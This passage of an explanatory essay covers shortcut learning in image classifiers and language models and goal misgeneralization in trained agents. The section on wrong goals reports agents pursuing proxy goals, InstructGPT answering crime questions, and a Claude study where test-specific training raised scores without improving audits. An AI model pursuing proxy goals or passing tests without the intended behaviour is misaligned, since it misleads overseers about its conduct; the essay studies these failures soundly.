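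A typical mask hides half of the text, so the input is still unnatural. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, kept the text complete. In one setup, they chose one of ten paraphrases for each of the 20 sentences in a story, then asked the model an unrelated question. They tested 16 models on 12 such setups, with 12,000 random versions of each setup. A sum with one term per choice, the equivalent of degree 1, typically explained about 75% of the variation in the log-odds of the answer. Low degree is therefore not just a side effect of masking. But the story was irrelevant to the question, so answering did not require combining information from different sentences.

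All these spectra describe how a model responds to variations of one text or template. They do not show which rule the model applies across texts, and nobody has written down the intended rule for comparison. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence, the highest of which requires new experiments that confirm a method's findings. They judge that SPEX only partly meets the first two levels, although Yu helped develop it.

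### Low frequencies in images

Images have their own frequency spectrum, and image classifiers can rely on a small part of it. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, 2026) studied tasks that depend on fine texture, such as classifying tissue slides, textiles and types of ground. They split each image into cosine waves, removed the waves in order of frequency, and trained a standard network, ResNet-50, from scratch at each step.

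Networks trained on complete images relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry background shading and camera effects. Removing these frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy on new images from the same source by up to 10%, but by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images of everyday objects. The researchers call this reliance a shortcut, but under Geirhos and colleagues' definitions, a rule that does worse even on new images from the same source is also overfitted.

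Fog is a clearer test of a shortcut because it changes the source of the images. It mainly affects low frequencies, and it cut the accuracy of networks trained on complete images by up to 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to what the network learned, because in the main experiment the researchers removed the low frequencies after adding the fog, which also removed much of the fog. On real photographs of objects against unfamiliar backgrounds, with no artificial fog to remove, the gains were 8% and 4%.

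Image frequency describes a pattern across the positions of one image, while Boolean degree describes the rule that maps images to labels. They are similar in that cosine waves and parities both form orthogonal bases, with the most gradually varying functions at the low end. In a two-pixel image, however, the low-frequency part, x₁ + x₂, and the high-frequency part, x₁ − x₂, both have degree 1. The parity x₁x₂ has degree 2 and is not a frequency component.

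Every frequency component of a larger image is also a weighted sum of pixels, so a network that uses shading instead of texture has not necessarily learned a lower-degree rule. Low frequencies carry most of an image's energy, which makes them more like the bright pixel in the experiments with the Muon optimizer than like a small parity. The study is good evidence that networks favor features that are easy to pick up, but it does not measure the degree of the functions they learn.

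### From wrong rules to wrong goals

In a system that acts, a wrong rule can amount to a wrong goal. The early experiments, from 2021 and 2022, used small agents in simple environments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on Procgen, a set of games with levels randomly generated to help agents generalize. The agents still pursued the wrong goal when the researchers changed the games slightly. A coin that is always in the same place works like a frozen bit, because "reach the coin" and "reach that place" earn the same reward. More varied training reduced the problem, just as letting a frozen bit vary would. Shah and colleagues added more cases in 2022, including the agents that followed a bad partner or kept collecting shields.

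*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why it matters whether an agent is incompetent or has the wrong goal. Suppose an agent plans with a model of its environment and a separate estimate of reward. Improving the environment model makes the agent more competent, but if the reward estimate is biased, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The paper repeats a conjecture that this kind of misgeneralization explains why InstructGPT, an early chat-style language model, competently answered questions its developers did not intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes.

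Rare counterexamples can also leave an agent with the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual training objective, maximizing average reward, with minimizing the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. If only 1% of levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, an agent that pursues the proxy may lose only about 1% of the achievable average reward, so training on average reward that stops slightly short of the optimum can leave the proxy in place. Minimizing the largest expected regret instead emphasizes the levels where the proxy does worst.

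The paper proves that misgeneralization is possible when training approximately optimizes the first objective, but not when it approximately optimizes the second. In grid worlds, training on random levels produced misgeneralization. Regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the best solution. These methods still need levels that distinguish the two goals, because pursuing the proxy goal incurs no regret if the coin never moves in any available level.

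*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) shows a similar pattern in older versions of Anthropic's Claude language models trained to behave better. Training on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better and cut the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

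A shortcut would explain the first result, but the result does not show that the learned rule was low-degree or even simple. The model could equally have memorized many details of the test's format. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to name a simpler rule and check that it predicts which audit cases the model fails.

### Does broad pretraining remove the problem?

Large models learn many tasks from broad data, so a feature that is constant in one part of their training data may vary in another. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training on many tasks favors the intended hidden variables. Both are reasons to expect fewer shortcuts than in a small network trained on bit strings.

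The image study partly supports this. Şirin and colleagues trained only a new last layer on top of fixed pretrained models. DINOv3, which has 840 million parameters, kept its accuracy when they removed the first few low frequencies. The smaller DINOv2 still gained up to 1.5% in accuracy on ordinary images and 4% on corrupted ones, so it had kept some of the shortcut. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, relied heavily on low frequencies, and its accuracy dropped sharply without them.

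Results for models pretrained on tissue images were just as mixed. Hibou-L still performed well when the low frequencies were removed, but CONCH, which was also trained on text, did not. On complete images, CONCH reached 82%, less than the 84% of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Removing the low frequencies raised the ResNet-50 to 88%, close to Hibou-L's 90%, although Hibou-L is more than ten times as large. These models differ in size, data and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these factors explains the results.

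Pretraining can also create a shortcut. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. They used SPEX to trace the error partly to the combination of "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". They suggest that the model had overfitted to the well-known version.

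Llama 3.2 3B was also right only 11.8% of the time. It made the same mistake as the other model, but apparently for different reasons, because different combinations of words misled it. Deleting the final sentence about the strain raised its accuracy to 20.8%, even though that sentence should have made the right answer more obvious.

Pretraining makes a model less likely to learn any particular shortcut, but it does not ensure that every relevant feature varies in the data. Narrow fine-tuning can also reintroduce ambiguity, because a model that represents both the intended rule and a shortcut still has to learn which one to use.

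### Does reasoning in text remove the problem?

A language model can compute the parity of 30 bits by following a general procedure one bit at a time, without having learned that parity from labeled strings. A model that can write and run programs can also find an unknown parity by applying Gaussian elimination to correctly labeled examples.

This objection is largely right for rules that are hard to learn but easy to state or compute. The lower bounds limit only what certain kinds of gradient training can put into a network's weights from labels alone. With written steps and tools, a model may still be able to compute a large intended parity that gradient descent can't find.

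The objection is weaker when the data fit several rules, as with a frozen bit, because reasoning from the examples alone can't show which one the designer meant. Unlike a small network, a language model can notice that several rules fit, ask which one is meant, or use an instruction that names it. Whether it does so depends on habits it acquired in training, where guessing the simpler rule may have earned just as much reward.
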